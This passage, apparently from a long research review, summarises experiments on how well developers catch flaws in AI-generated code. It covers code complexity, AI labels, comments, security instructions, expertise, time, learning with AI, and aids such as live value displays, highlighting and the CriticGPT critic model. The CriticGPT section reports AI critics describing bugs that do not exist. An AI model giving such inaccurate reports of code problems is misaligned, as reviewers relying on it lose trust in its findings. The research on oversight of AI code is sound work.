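The reader then has to put these together. Suppose someone borrows a book on 1 March and doesn't renew it, and the library is closed on 8 March. The book is due on 16 March. On that day, the subtraction gives 15, taking off the closed day leaves 14, and the program reports the book as late a day too early.

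The line about closed days contains both `<` and `<=`, so it looks like the obvious place for an off-by-one error, but it is correct. A reviewer who spends a minute confirming this may feel they have checked the boundaries and so accept the revision.

### Complexity and acceptance

Singh and colleagues gave each of their 385 participants either simple or complex code and a proposed revision labeled as written by a human or an AI. Some of the revisions were incorrect.

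Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex (significant at the 0.05 level). Accepting an incorrect revision is fairly direct evidence that a participant missed the problem, although a few may have noticed it and thought it too minor to matter.

Statistical significance doesn't show how much complexity matters, but the sample size allows a rough estimate of the smallest gap the experiment could detect. If the participants were spread evenly, about 96 people saw an incorrect revision of simple code and another 96 saw an incorrect revision of complex code. If about half of them accepted it, a simple comparison would reach significance only if the two groups' acceptance rates differed by at least 14 percentage points or so. With acceptance rates closer to 20%, a gap of about 11 points would be enough. The observed effect was therefore probably not tiny, although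 significant results from a single experiment tend to overestimate the true effect.

It also matters what happens to correct revisions. These invented numbers show why:

| | Incorrect revisions accepted | Correct revisions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple code | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Complex code, if reviewers accept more of everything | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Complex code, if reviewers judge less well | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

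Complexity doubles the acceptance of incorrect revisions in both of the lower rows. In the middle row, reviewers have only become more willing to accept revisions, which is a change in bias. In the bottom row, they have become worse at telling correct revisions from incorrect ones, which is a loss of sensitivity. The increase Singh and colleagues report fits either explanation. If reviewers also rejected fewer correct revisions, that would suggest a change in bias, whereas rejecting more of them would suggest a loss of sensitivity.

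Asking reviewers to justify each acceptance could help those who accept suggestions too readily, but it would do little for those who have tried to follow the code and failed.

### Mental load and one-click acceptance

Singh and colleagues hypothesized that complex code increases mental load and uncertainty, which leads reviewers to rely on rules of thumb and on the suggestion in front of them. The library example makes this plausible, because a reader of the complex version has to keep four facts in mind while working out a date but can accept the revision with one click.

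Research from before AI assistants gives the idea some support. *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance* describes an experiment with 50 participants, based on the similar hypothesis that people review larger and more complex changes less well because these increase mental load. Reviewers were more effective on smaller changes. But those with greater working memory capacity did better only on certain kinds of defects, so mental load is unlikely to explain every missed bug.

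Case, Ore and Stolee study a closely related skill, comparative code comprehension, which means understanding how two pieces of code behave relative to each other. A reviewer needs it to judge any revision. They cite earlier research in which students were only 44% accurate at this kind of task, but suspect that the complexity of the tasks made this figure artificially low. The result may therefore not hold for simple code.

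Developers accepted more wrong revisions in complex code, as the mental load hypothesis predicts, but there are other possible explanations. Complex code has more places where a mistake could be. It may also use a language feature the reader has never learned, in which case even a rested reader with plenty of time would miss the mistake. A study could isolate mental load by giving all participants the same code and having half of them remember a list of numbers while they review it. If that group accepted more wrong revisions, the difference could not be due to the code.

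The experiment provides even less evidence about the effect of accepting a suggestion with a single click, because the researchers varied the complexity and the label, not the effort needed to accept. They could have tested this effect by having some participants type the revision themselves, since people who have to type `>=` may be more likely to wonder whether it should be `>`.

Evidence from companies and open-source projects suggests that ready-made suggestions don't always speed up code review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a system at Meta that writes a revision in response to a reviewer's comment and shows a preview below the comment once the revision has passed automatic checks. The developer can review and edit all the suggestions, then publish the accepted ones with one button. When Meta also showed the AI's revisions to reviewers, reviews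 became substantially slower. *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (2025) reports that pull requests with suggested changes were more likely to be accepted but took longer to resolve. Neither result shows whether people used the extra time to find mistakes.

At Meta, the person who accepts the revision usually wrote the surrounding code. Complexity may cause fewer mistakes among these authors than among experiment participants, who have never seen the code before and have to work out what `days_out` counts. But authors may also defer to whoever made the suggestion. The study of pull requests found that experienced project members often use suggestions to teach newcomers, and newcomers may not expect those suggestions to contain bugs.

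### Human and AI suggestions

Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect of labelling a revision as AI-written on participants' decisions. They also found no statistical support for complexity having a different effect on revisions with that label, and they describe any such differences as preliminary and exploratory.

The first of these results agrees with the Microsoft experiment by Butler and colleagues, in which disclosing AI use didn't change engineers' ratings. The first result is more relevant to detection because participants had to make decisions about code that was sometimes wrong. But it doesn't rule out an effect, because on the same rough assumptions as before, the margin of error for the label's effect on accepting incorrect revisions is also about 14 percentage points. An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect that many teams would consider worthwhile,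 such as 8% fewer people accepting a wrong revision.

The evidence on whether the label changes the effect of complexity is even weaker, because testing this means comparing four groups of about 48 people, which raises the margin of error to about 28 points. Complexity could matter much more for AI suggestions than for human ones, and the experiment could have missed it.

In surveys, however, developers say they are warier of AI-written code than of human-written code. In the survey of 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 64.9% said they had less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones. If they were still uncertain at the end of a review, 19.4% said they would block a human's pull request and 43.9% said they would block an AI's. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers said they were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation,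 even if the changes had passed the project's automated checks. Their willingness fell for all eight types of change in the survey, and fell most for refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does.

Part of the conflict may come from the order and wording of the second survey's questions. Respondents always answered about human-written changes first, and the question about AI-written changes mentioned additional human explanation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* therefore treats the differences as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship. People also may not behave as they say they would. A real pull request from an AI differs from a human one in more than its label. Respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, for example, worried about who would be responsible for the code. An experiment that attaches different labels to the same revision leaves out such concerns, so both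 results could be right.

Decisions in real software projects don't settle the question either. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares the changes suggested by human reviewers with those suggested by AI agents that review code. Developers adopted 56.5% of the human suggestions and 16.6% of the AI ones. This gap doesn't establish a bias against AI, because the two sets of suggestions weren't matched for quality. In a sample of AI suggestions that developers didn't adopt, the most common reason was that the code was wrong (28.7% of cases), so in those cases the developers had caught a mistake. Calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how many of the adopted suggestions were wrong.

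The AI suggestions that developers adopted increased code size and complexity more than the human suggestions they adopted. If complexity makes people more likely to accept mistakes, each adopted AI suggestion could make the next one slightly harder to check. No experiment has tested this over a series of suggestions, but such an effect would be a good reason to care about complexity even when the code works.

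Habit may also influence which suggestions developers accept. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that accepted suggestions came disproportionately from developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past. This could be due to habit, but those developers could also be working on tasks the AI is good at. Accepted suggestions also tended to have less code before them. The analysis doesn't cover whether the suggestions were correct.

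### Comments and adoption

AI models often explain their code in comments, which don't affect how the code runs. After their pilot, Li and colleagues tested whether such comments make programmers use more of the code. They recruited people with JavaScript experience through the research recruitment site Prolific and kept 173 of the 251 responses. Of these participants, 80 worked in IT and 53 were students in related fields. Half had programmed for three years or less.

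Each person got one of five problems from the programming practice website LeetCode and had up to ten minutes to solve it alone. They then saw a solution by ChatGPT 4, with or without comments, and had up to ten more minutes to revise their own code. The researchers told them that an AI had written the solution and that they could use all, part or none of it.

Li and colleagues measured adoption by comparing each participant's final code with the AI's solution. Ignoring comments, they calculated what percentage of the participant's code matched the AI's and what percentage of the AI's code appeared in the participant's. For example, if a participant submitted 10 lines, the AI's solution had 8, and 6 lines were identical, the percentages would be 60% and 75%. They calculated both percentages again with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that detects similar code structure even when someone has renamed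 the variables. Then they combined the four numbers into one similarity score.

Participants who saw comments ended up with code more similar to the AI's (p = 0.027). The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.64, so the effect could be tiny or quite large. The paper describes its overall statistical model as significant but gives a p-value of 0.46, which is probably a misprint because the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.046.

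Every AI solution passed all of LeetCode's tests, so the score doesn't measure whether people missed mistakes. Copying the whole solution was a good decision, at least if the aim was working code, and people who rejected it may have been too suspicious. More adoption could even mean that comments helped people understand the code.

Similarity is also an imperfect measure of adoption. Short problems have few sensible solutions, so two people can write nearly the same code independently. Random assignment accounts for this when comparing the groups, but chance similarity still makes the overall level of adoption hard to interpret. Li and colleagues write that the AI's solution influenced 95.95% of participants, because only seven left their code unchanged after seeing it. But the others had also been given more time, and some may have fixed their own bugs.

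The researchers also excluded people whose final code was so simple that it showed no real effort. This rule never excluded anyone who had copied the AI's solution, so it probably inflated the adoption rate. It could also have distorted the comparison if comments persuaded people who would otherwise have submitted trivial code to copy the solution instead.

Li and colleagues conclude that comments increase adoption regardless of expertise, which they estimated from participants' self-reported experience, JavaScript skill and familiarity with the topic. They found no significant interaction between comments and expertise (p = 0.92), but the estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The confidence interval is consistent with comments having almost no effect on people one standard deviation above average in expertise, and also with the effect on them being nearly twice as large.

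Participants' attitudes towards AI, such as how much they trusted it, didn't significantly predict adoption either. This also suggests that developers who say in surveys that they distrust AI code may not use less of it.

We don't yet know whether comments also lead people to accept incorrect code, and Li and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with faulty solutions. An earlier study they cite found that even poor comments make code seem more readable, so a comment could reassure people without helping them understand the code. The effect probably depends a lot on the comment's content. In the library program, the comment "late once a book has been out for 14 days" would make the faulty `>=` look deliberate, while "late from the day after the due date" would contradict the code and give an attentive reader a good chance of finding the mistake.

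## How expertise, time and instructions change detection

Experienced developers presumably catch more flaws than beginners, and different kinds of experience help in different ways. Suppose a program hashes passwords with MD5 and, when a database query fails, logs the whole query, including the user's password. General programming experience helps a reviewer follow what the code does. A reviewer with security knowledge knows that MD5 is unfit for passwords. Someone familiar with the codebase might know that every employee can read the log, and someone who has used the particular AI tool might know that it often uses outdated hash functions.

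Researchers often combine these kinds of experience into one measure, as Li and colleagues did in the experiment on code comments. If only one kind helps with a task, the combined measure can hide its effect. Years of programming also partly reflect exposure to vulnerabilities, because people who have programmed longer have usually come across more of them.

### Programming and security experience in the Gemini study

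Jost and colleagues estimated the effects of programming experience and security experience separately. They hired freelance developers through Upwork to complete a small Python web application in which users register, log in, and add or delete links to their websites. The researchers supplied most of the program and left four functions for participants to write. They asked all participants to pay attention to security.

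One group worked without AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version, which ran on a different model. After the researchers excluded 30 people for breaking the rules about which AI tools to use, each group had 53 people. The median participant had programmed for five years.

Two researchers checked the 138 working programs for five vulnerabilities and gave one point for each that a program avoided. The five were weak password storage, SQL injection, missing input validation, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. In cross-site scripting, an attacker saves code in a text field, such as the name of a link, and the code runs in another user's browser when they view the page. In cross-site request forgery, another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, such as one that deletes a link.

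The table shows the share of working programs with each vulnerability.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Missing input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Mean security score (out of 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

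People with Gemini scored slightly higher, but the difference between the three groups wasn't significant (p = 0.077). Programming experience did have a significant effect. In the paper's regression table, about five more years of experience (one standard deviation) was associated with 23% higher odds of avoiding a vulnerability (95% confidence interval 5% to 45%). The text also gives a figure of 43%, but that corresponds to an average success rate of 30%, and participants avoided 41% of the vulnerabilities. Raising the odds by 23% from that 41% baseline gives a success rate of about 46%, or about a quarter of one extra vulnerability avoided out of five. Experience explained little of the variation between people.

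Security experience had no significant effect, and people who had it scored lower on average (1.95 points) than people who didn't (2.20). Jost and colleagues suggest that those with security experience may have been overconfident and paid less attention. This is less convincing as a general explanation because, among participants without AI, those with and without security experience scored almost the same (1.81 and 1.80). Most of the difference came from the group with paid Gemini, where 31 people with security experience averaged 2.00 and 19 people without it averaged 2.68. Perhaps those with experience overrode good advice from Gemini, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers did not test whether the effect of security experience depended on the tool.

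The measure of security experience was also crude, because participants counted as experienced whether they had taken one course or worked for a security company. Only four participants mentioned protecting their program against cross-site request forgery, and nearly every program was vulnerable to it. Evidently, many people with "security experience" lacked the knowledge they needed for this task.

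Participants in all three groups rated the security of their code fairly highly, with averages between 5.2 and 5.5 on what appears to be a seven-point scale, although the typical program avoided only two of the five vulnerabilities.

The study provides only an indirect measure of detection. Eleven Gemini users said that their knowledge or experience helped them check its output, and Jost and colleagues think this might explain the benefit of programming experience. But they estimated a single effect of experience for all three groups, including the people who had no AI output to check. Experienced developers may simply write safer code. Participants worked remotely and submitted only their final programs, so the researchers couldn't see what Gemini had suggested or what participants had rejected.

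The study didn't test the other two kinds of experience. Every participant was new to the codebase, and only one of the 159 said they didn't commonly use any AI tools. The researchers asked which tools people used but left the answers out of the model.

### Which reviewers find a vulnerability

The 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues provides a baseline for human-written code: 65% of reviewers found a SQL injection and 21% found an unchecked quantity. Of the 146 reviewers, 105 had developed software professionally for at least three years, but neither years of professional experience nor years of Java experience significantly predicted who found the vulnerability.

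Two other answers did predict it: how often people had reviewed code in the past year, and how much they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Recent practice and a habit of looking for security problems may therefore matter more than seniority. But participants answered these questions after their review, when they already knew the study was about security. Spotting a SQL injection may have made them more likely to describe themselves as security-minded.

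Each program also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 of the 146 reviewers found. Braz and colleagues found no significant relationship between finding the bug and finding the vulnerability. If detection depended only on general skill or effort, the same reviewers should have tended to find both.

After being warned that the code contained a vulnerability, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection (46%) found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity (13%) did. The second look may also have helped, but the gap between the two flaws suggests that people miss vulnerabilities for different reasons. Many reviewers could recognize a SQL injection once they were looking for one, and several said they had concentrated on good programming practice the first time. Most of those who missed the unchecked quantity couldn't find it even after the warning.

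### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

A later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), used a comparison group to test the effect of instructions. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that let users register for a website. The code had the same two flaws as the example at the start of this section. It hashed passwords with MD5, and when a query failed, it logged the query with the user's email address and unencrypted password.

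The researchers randomly assigned participants to four sets of instructions. One group did an ordinary review. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third also had a checklist of 22 questions, adapted from one by the security organization OWASP. The fourth had a checklist with only the seven questions relevant to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two flaws.

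| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security review | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Security review, 22 questions | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Security review, 7 questions | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Asking people to look for security problems made them about three times as likely to find one. Of those given any of the three security instructions, 72% found at least one flaw, compared with 24% of those doing an ordinary review. Braz and colleagues describe detection as eight times as likely, but that figure is an odds ratio.

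The checklists produced no significant further improvement, but they may still have helped. For MD5, a 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the short checklist runs from 13 percentage points worse to 28 points better, which includes benefits that many companies would want. Some participants said a checklist question made them go back to code they had skipped. Others read the checklist only after finishing their review, or ignored it.

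Participants' explanations help show whether they missed a vulnerability because they weren't thinking about security or because they didn't know enough to recognize it. The only person to find the logged password in an ordinary review worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. When the researchers asked for a security review, nearly half of the reviewers found it, which suggests that most of these people already understood the danger but needed a reason to think about it. Most of those who missed the MD5 problem despite the instruction said they hadn't known enough. One participant with a checklist had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice, a mistake that a reminder to check the hash function can't correct.

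Years of experience again made no significant difference. Thinking about vulnerabilities when writing code predicted detection of the logged password, as it had predicted detection in 2021.

The effect of the instruction is too large to be due to chance, but the study has two limitations. All the code contained vulnerabilities, so the experiment can't measure how many false alarms a security review would cause in code without them. Also, 357 of the 522 people who opened the study didn't finish it. If the longer instructions made people who weren't interested in security quit, the instructions would look more effective than they were.

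### From human-written to AI-generated code

Both review experiments used code written by people, before AI assistants were common. Their main finding should still apply to AI-generated code, because a reviewer who isn't thinking about security will overlook a password in a log whoever wrote the line. Assistants have also produced the same kinds of flaws, such as injectable queries, and the altered assistant in the password experiment recommended MD5. People who don't know what is wrong with MD5 face much the same difficulty whether they are reviewing a colleague's code or an assistant's.

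The detection rates are less likely to apply to AI-generated code. How many flaws reviewers find depends heavily on which flaws the code has, as the gap between 65% and 21% shows, and AI-generated code could contain a different mix. Its reviewers may also have requested the code themselves, so they start with an idea of what it should do and want to get on with their work.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and AI, then watched 14 of them complete programming tasks with Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent. The task descriptions contained no security requirements. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned.

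One of those two had asked for a function that lets users update their profiles. In simplified form, the first of these lines shows the flaw and the second a safe alternative:

```python
user_id = request.json["user_id"]
user_id = session["user_id"]
```

The first line takes the user's identity from the request, so anyone can change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The second takes it from the session, which the server creates at login. The task had asked for a function that accepts a user ID in the request, so the agent's code followed the description. The developer saw immediately that nothing checked whose ID it was. The other successful developer asked the agent whether any security concerns remained and learned about a kind of attack he hadn't considered.

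These developers had just discussed security in an interview, and some had described the same problems they then overlooked. The discussion evidently did much less to help developers find vulnerabilities than a direct instruction to look for them in the code, although the tasks were too different for a numerical comparison.

Bappy and colleagues report that experience did not predict who caught the problems. They grouped people by whether they had started their careers before, during or after the spread of AI tools, which mixes programming experience with experience of AI. One of six developers in the earliest group caught the problems, compared with one of four in the middle group and none of four in the latest. Nobody had worked as a developer for more than five years. With so few successes and such a narrow range of experience, the study could hardly have found an effect of experience,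 and the researchers call their findings exploratory.

Familiarity with the codebase remains the least tested of the four kinds of experience. In both review experiments, the researchers wrote new code so that nobody would have an advantage. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out knowledge that reviewers at work often rely on. For example, someone who maintains a payroll system may see immediately how a negative number of days would affect later parts of the program.

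### Urgency and time spent

Time can also affect a review through the time available, the time the reviewer spends, and time pressure, which is the feeling of having to hurry. A reviewer with a free afternoon may still spend only five minutes on a change because a colleague is waiting for it.

Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, studied urgency with an eye tracker. Each of the 37 participants, all students, reviewed six bug fixes for a Java charting program and decided whether to accept them. They had up to ten minutes per fix and could run the program's tests. The researchers varied whether a fix was labelled high or low priority and whether it was attributed to a senior or junior developer.

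One sentence in the paper's methods section describes a different task, in which participants fixed two bugs with help from either a colleague or GitHub Copilot. According to a figure caption, people put more visual effort into evaluating outputs and errors when they used Copilot than when a colleague helped them. But the paper's text and tables give no numbers or statistical test for this comparison and otherwise cover only the review of labelled bug fixes, so the paper is very weak evidence about AI assistance.

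The researchers did measure correctness, unlike those in some of the other eye-tracking experiments:

| | High priority | Low priority | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 70% | 63% | 0.3 |
| Fixes accepted | 56% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Time spent | 449 s | 406 s | 0.04 |
| Total fixation time | 271 s | 236 s | 0.03 |

People spent 43 seconds longer on fixes labelled as high priority and looked more at the relevant tests. They also rated the overall quality of these fixes higher, although the label had nothing to do with the code. The difference in correct decisions could easily be chance. If half of the 222 reviews had each label, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 percentage points worse to 19 points better with the high-priority label. The figures for correct decisions also count accepting a bad fix and rejecting a good one together, so they don't show whether people missed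 fewer bugs. The author's seniority made no significant difference to correctness or time.

The high-priority label probably made the fixes seem important without putting people under much pressure. Everyone had the same ten minutes, and nobody gained anything by finishing early. At work, an urgent fix often comes with a deadline, which could make people review it faster and less carefully, but the experiment provides no evidence about that.

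### Longer reviews and more detections

In *Less is More*, people who spent longer on their review were more likely to find the logged password, even after the researchers controlled for instructions and experience. The association was weaker for MD5 and not statistically significant. The correlation doesn't establish that giving reviewers more time would improve detection.

Suppose half of all reviewers are careful and find 60% of the flaws in 20 minutes, while the other half find 20% in 10 minutes. The longer reviews would find three times as many flaws, but giving the quick reviewers another 10 minutes might not help them find more, because they don't know what to look for. Controlling for years of experience doesn't solve this problem, since experience may have little to do with how careful or interested a reviewer is.

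Finding a problem can also make a review longer. Someone who spots a password in a log, for example, will probably check where it came from and then write a comment about it.

Confusion can distort the correlation in the opposite direction. Novices sometimes look at code longer because they don't understand it, so slow reviewers may include both the most careful and the most confused. The correlation could then be close to zero even if extra time helps a great deal.

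To measure the effect of extra time, researchers would have to randomly assign people different time limits, such as 5, 10 or 20 minutes, to review the same code. They would also need to include some sound code, since people with more time may report more problems even where there are none. Braz and colleagues recorded review times but did not assign them, and Yabesi and colleagues gave everyone the same limit. The priority label in the second experiment lengthened reviews but also changed where people looked, so even a clear improvement in correctness wouldn't have shown the effect of time alone.

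### Learning to debug with AI help

Reviewers acquire much of their skill by writing and debugging code, and AI tools now do more of that work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how this affects learning by randomly assigning developers to learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant, then giving them a quiz. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something such as a reply from a server. *When the Scaffold Stays On* reports that the study had 52 participants.

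According to the summary by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, participants with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67% (p = 0.01), with the largest gap on debugging questions. The overall difference is 0.74 standard deviations. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be modest or very large. Participants with AI finished in about 23 minutes and those without it in about 25, which wasn't a significant difference.

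One possible reason is that people without AI made more mistakes. The Decoder, a news site, reports that they ran into significantly more errors specific to Trio. Working out what caused an error teaches people something about how the library behaves, and those whose assistant writes working code may never see the error.

How people used the assistant also seems to matter. Participants who had the AI write or debug their code scored far lower than those who stayed mentally engaged with the task. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so weaker programmers may have delegated more. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that these subgroups were small and that Shen and Tamkin did not formally test where the effect was concentrated.

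The debugging result is relevant to future reviewers because finding a flaw takes some of the same understanding as debugging, namely seeing that code is wrong and why. Having an AI write the code affects both expertise and familiarity, since the developer learns less about the library and has to review a program they haven't worked through.

Shen and Tamkin measured quiz answers about a library that was new to participants, not how often they detected flaws in AI-generated code. The trial doesn't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have, or that the gap would persist after months of practice. Researchers could test this by giving AI help to a random half of a group of beginners for a year, then asking everyone to review unfamiliar code with seeded flaws and no assistant.

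## Experiments on aids for the reviewer

Telling reviewers to look for security problems takes little effort, and in one experiment it roughly tripled detection. Tools can also give reviewers information about the particular code by showing the values a program computes, marking the places most likely to be wrong, or listing suspected problems. Reviewers can take a computed value as fact, but they have to check a marked place or a suspected problem, which takes time they could have spent reading the code.

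### Showing what the code does

The function below is adapted from a task in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023). It should return the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text. If several pairs tie, it should return the one that comes first in the alphabet.

```python
def most_common_pair(text):
    # ties go to the pair that comes first in the alphabet
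    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

For the text `tatagag`, the function returns `ta` when it should return `ag`. After the loop, `counts` contains `{'ta': 2, 'at': 1, 'ag': 2, 'ga': 1}`, so `ta` and `ag` are tied, and the tie should go to `ag`. Python's `max` returns whichever tied pair it meets first, so the comment is wrong. The output looks reasonable, and the mistake is easier to see in the counts than in the code.

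Ferdowsi and colleagues tested an editor that shows such values beside the code and updates them after every change, a technique called live programming. Of the 17 participants, 15 were students. They had ten minutes to choose from five AI suggestions for the letter-pair task, and another ten for a task about statistics on dogs. Eight participants had the live display, while the other nine had to run the code themselves and add print statements to see intermediate values.

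None of the suggestions for the letter-pair task was correct. Three of the nine people without the display unknowingly submitted a wrong solution, while nobody with the display did. One of the three never ran the code, and the other two tested only one suggestion and missed the tie. One of these two had relied on the comments to choose a suggestion, and the chosen suggestion began with an incorrect comment that it resolved ties alphabetically. The experiment by Li and colleagues left open whether comments lead people to accept incorrect code, but a comment seems to have done so for at least one person here.

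With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.206). On the dog task, where two of the five suggestions were correct, three people without the display failed and nobody with it did, which gives the same p-value. The three ran out of time while still checking the suggestions. Ferdowsi and colleagues call this under-reliance, but the experiment doesn't show how often people reject correct code, with or without the display.

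Five of the nine participants without the display accounted for all six failures, and none of the eight who had it failed. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. This is suggestive, but the comparison mixes two kinds of failure and was not part of the planned analysis.

The recordings give a better idea of how the display helped. Five of the eight people who had it discovered the tie by looking at intermediate values, while only one person without it did. On the dog task, people with the display also spent a median of 14% of their time reading the list of suggestions, compared with 30% for people without it.

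A live display only shows what happens for the inputs someone has chosen. If the text contains no tie, the counts look fine. For the injectable database query, the display would show a normal query for `Physics`, and the reviewer would still have to think of typing a quotation mark. A live display should therefore help more with ordinary bugs than with vulnerabilities that only an unusual input reveals.

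### Highlighting improbable code and likely edits

Another aid marks the parts of the code that deserve a closer look. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing what to mark.

The first uses the model's probabilities. A model writes code one token at a time, and before each token it calculates how probable each possible next token is. A tool can highlight the tokens to which the model gave a low probability. But a low probability often means only that there were several good options. When naming a variable, for example, a model might give `total` a probability of 40%, `result` 35% and `count` 25%. Whichever it picks will look uncertain, although all three would work. The same model might give `>=` a probability of 95% where `>` is correct, because similar programs usually have `>=` there, and the tool would not highlight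 the error.

The second signal is how likely a programmer is to change the token. To estimate this, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked programmers to correct solutions that OpenAI's Codex model had written for small Python problems. Six people worked on each solution. If four of the six changed a token, its estimated edit probability was 67%, and the tool highlighted it. For the first signal, the researchers highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694, a threshold they chose so that both methods would mark about the same amount of code.

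One of the solutions should have converted a number to base 7, but it added an unnecessary zero to every answer. The edit-based method highlighted only that zero, while the probability-based method highlighted correct words such as `if`, `else` and `return`.

Thirty programmers at a large technology company then corrected three solutions each, with up to ten minutes per solution. Each person worked once without highlights and once with each type.

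| Average per solution | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 | 0.002 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% | 0.145 |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 | 0.009 |

When the tool highlighted tokens that were likely to be edited, participants changed 65% of them, compared with 47% when they worked without highlights. Highlighting improbable tokens made little difference (26% compared with 23%). One participant said there were so many of these highlights that they became noise.

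It is less clear whether either method helped people detect mistakes. The differences in unit test results were not significant, and they depended heavily on how fast people worked. On two of the three problems, everyone who finished in time passed all the tests. Overall, 70% of people ran out of time when the tool highlighted nothing or improbable tokens, compared with 44% when it highlighted likely edits.

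The base 7 problem gives a hint about bug detection because removing the zero made the code pass the tests but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine people who saw likely edits highlighted submitted this incomplete repair, as did three of the ten who saw improbable tokens highlighted and two of the eleven who saw no highlights. The three who saw likely edits highlighted submitted it fastest, after 6.8 minutes on average. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too much on the highlight, but these groups are far too small to tell.

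The edit-based method also had an advantage that an ordinary tool would lack, because people had already corrected exactly the same code. The researchers intended it as a proof of concept and suggest that a general version could learn from records of programmers' edits. Such a tool would also tend to miss the problems that programmers miss. Most developers in the experiment by Oh and colleagues left their database query open to injection, so a model trained on their edits would be unlikely to highlight it.

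### AI critics and seeded bugs

Some participants said they couldn't tell whether to delete the highlighted code or add something to it. Unlike a highlight, a written comment can explain what is wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on code by ChatGPT. In one example, ChatGPT's code for the restricted-folder task from the Stanford experiment checked only how the file path began. CriticGPT's comment explained that symbolic links and folders with similar names could get around this check.

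To test the critic, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had found it in a review. McAleese and colleagues wanted difficult bugs, so they asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Contractors also reviewed the altered code without AI help. They had a median of five years of Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on an answer. They could run the code and consult documentation.

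CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also did not know the libraries in the code, and some bugs were hard to find. The researchers believe other people could have beaten the models, so the result applies to these contractors rather than to expert reviewers in general.

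They also used answers with mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had already spotted. Raters preferred the AI's criticism of these naturally occurring errors to a human's in 63% of cases. A rater may prefer a criticism for being clearer or more detailed, so this figure isn't a detection rate. These bugs were also easier for people to spot, as one would expect of bugs that a contractor had already found.

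The critics sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. Longer reviews tended to catch more real bugs but also contained more invented and trivial ones. CriticGPT has a setting for this trade-off. It generates 28 samples for each answer and selects the one with the highest value of

*estimated quality + λ × number of highlighted passages*

A second model, trained on human ratings of criticisms, estimates the quality. Each highlighted passage has a comment, so raising λ favours reviews with more comments. In signal detection terms, this gives the critic a more liberal bias but doesn't necessarily increase its sensitivity.

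McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft they could edit. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones. These human-AI teams wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone, but they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did. The contractors mostly helped by removing invented problems, and seem to have found few bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

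### What a supplied review leaves out

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes a controlled experiment in which expert developers reviewed code containing bugs the researchers had injected. Developers who started from an AI-generated review reported more low-severity issues than those who reviewed the code manually. They did not find more of the injected bugs, which were the high-severity issues, and they didn't save any time.

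Developers who are given a review can miss as many serious bugs as those without one, even when the review mentions some of them, because it also influences where they look. The longest AI review in the experiment listed 14 issues in a program that generates mazes. A developer who spent a minute checking each issue would spend 14 minutes on code the AI flagged. Serious bugs elsewhere would get less attention, and checking a long list of comments can make the review feel complete.

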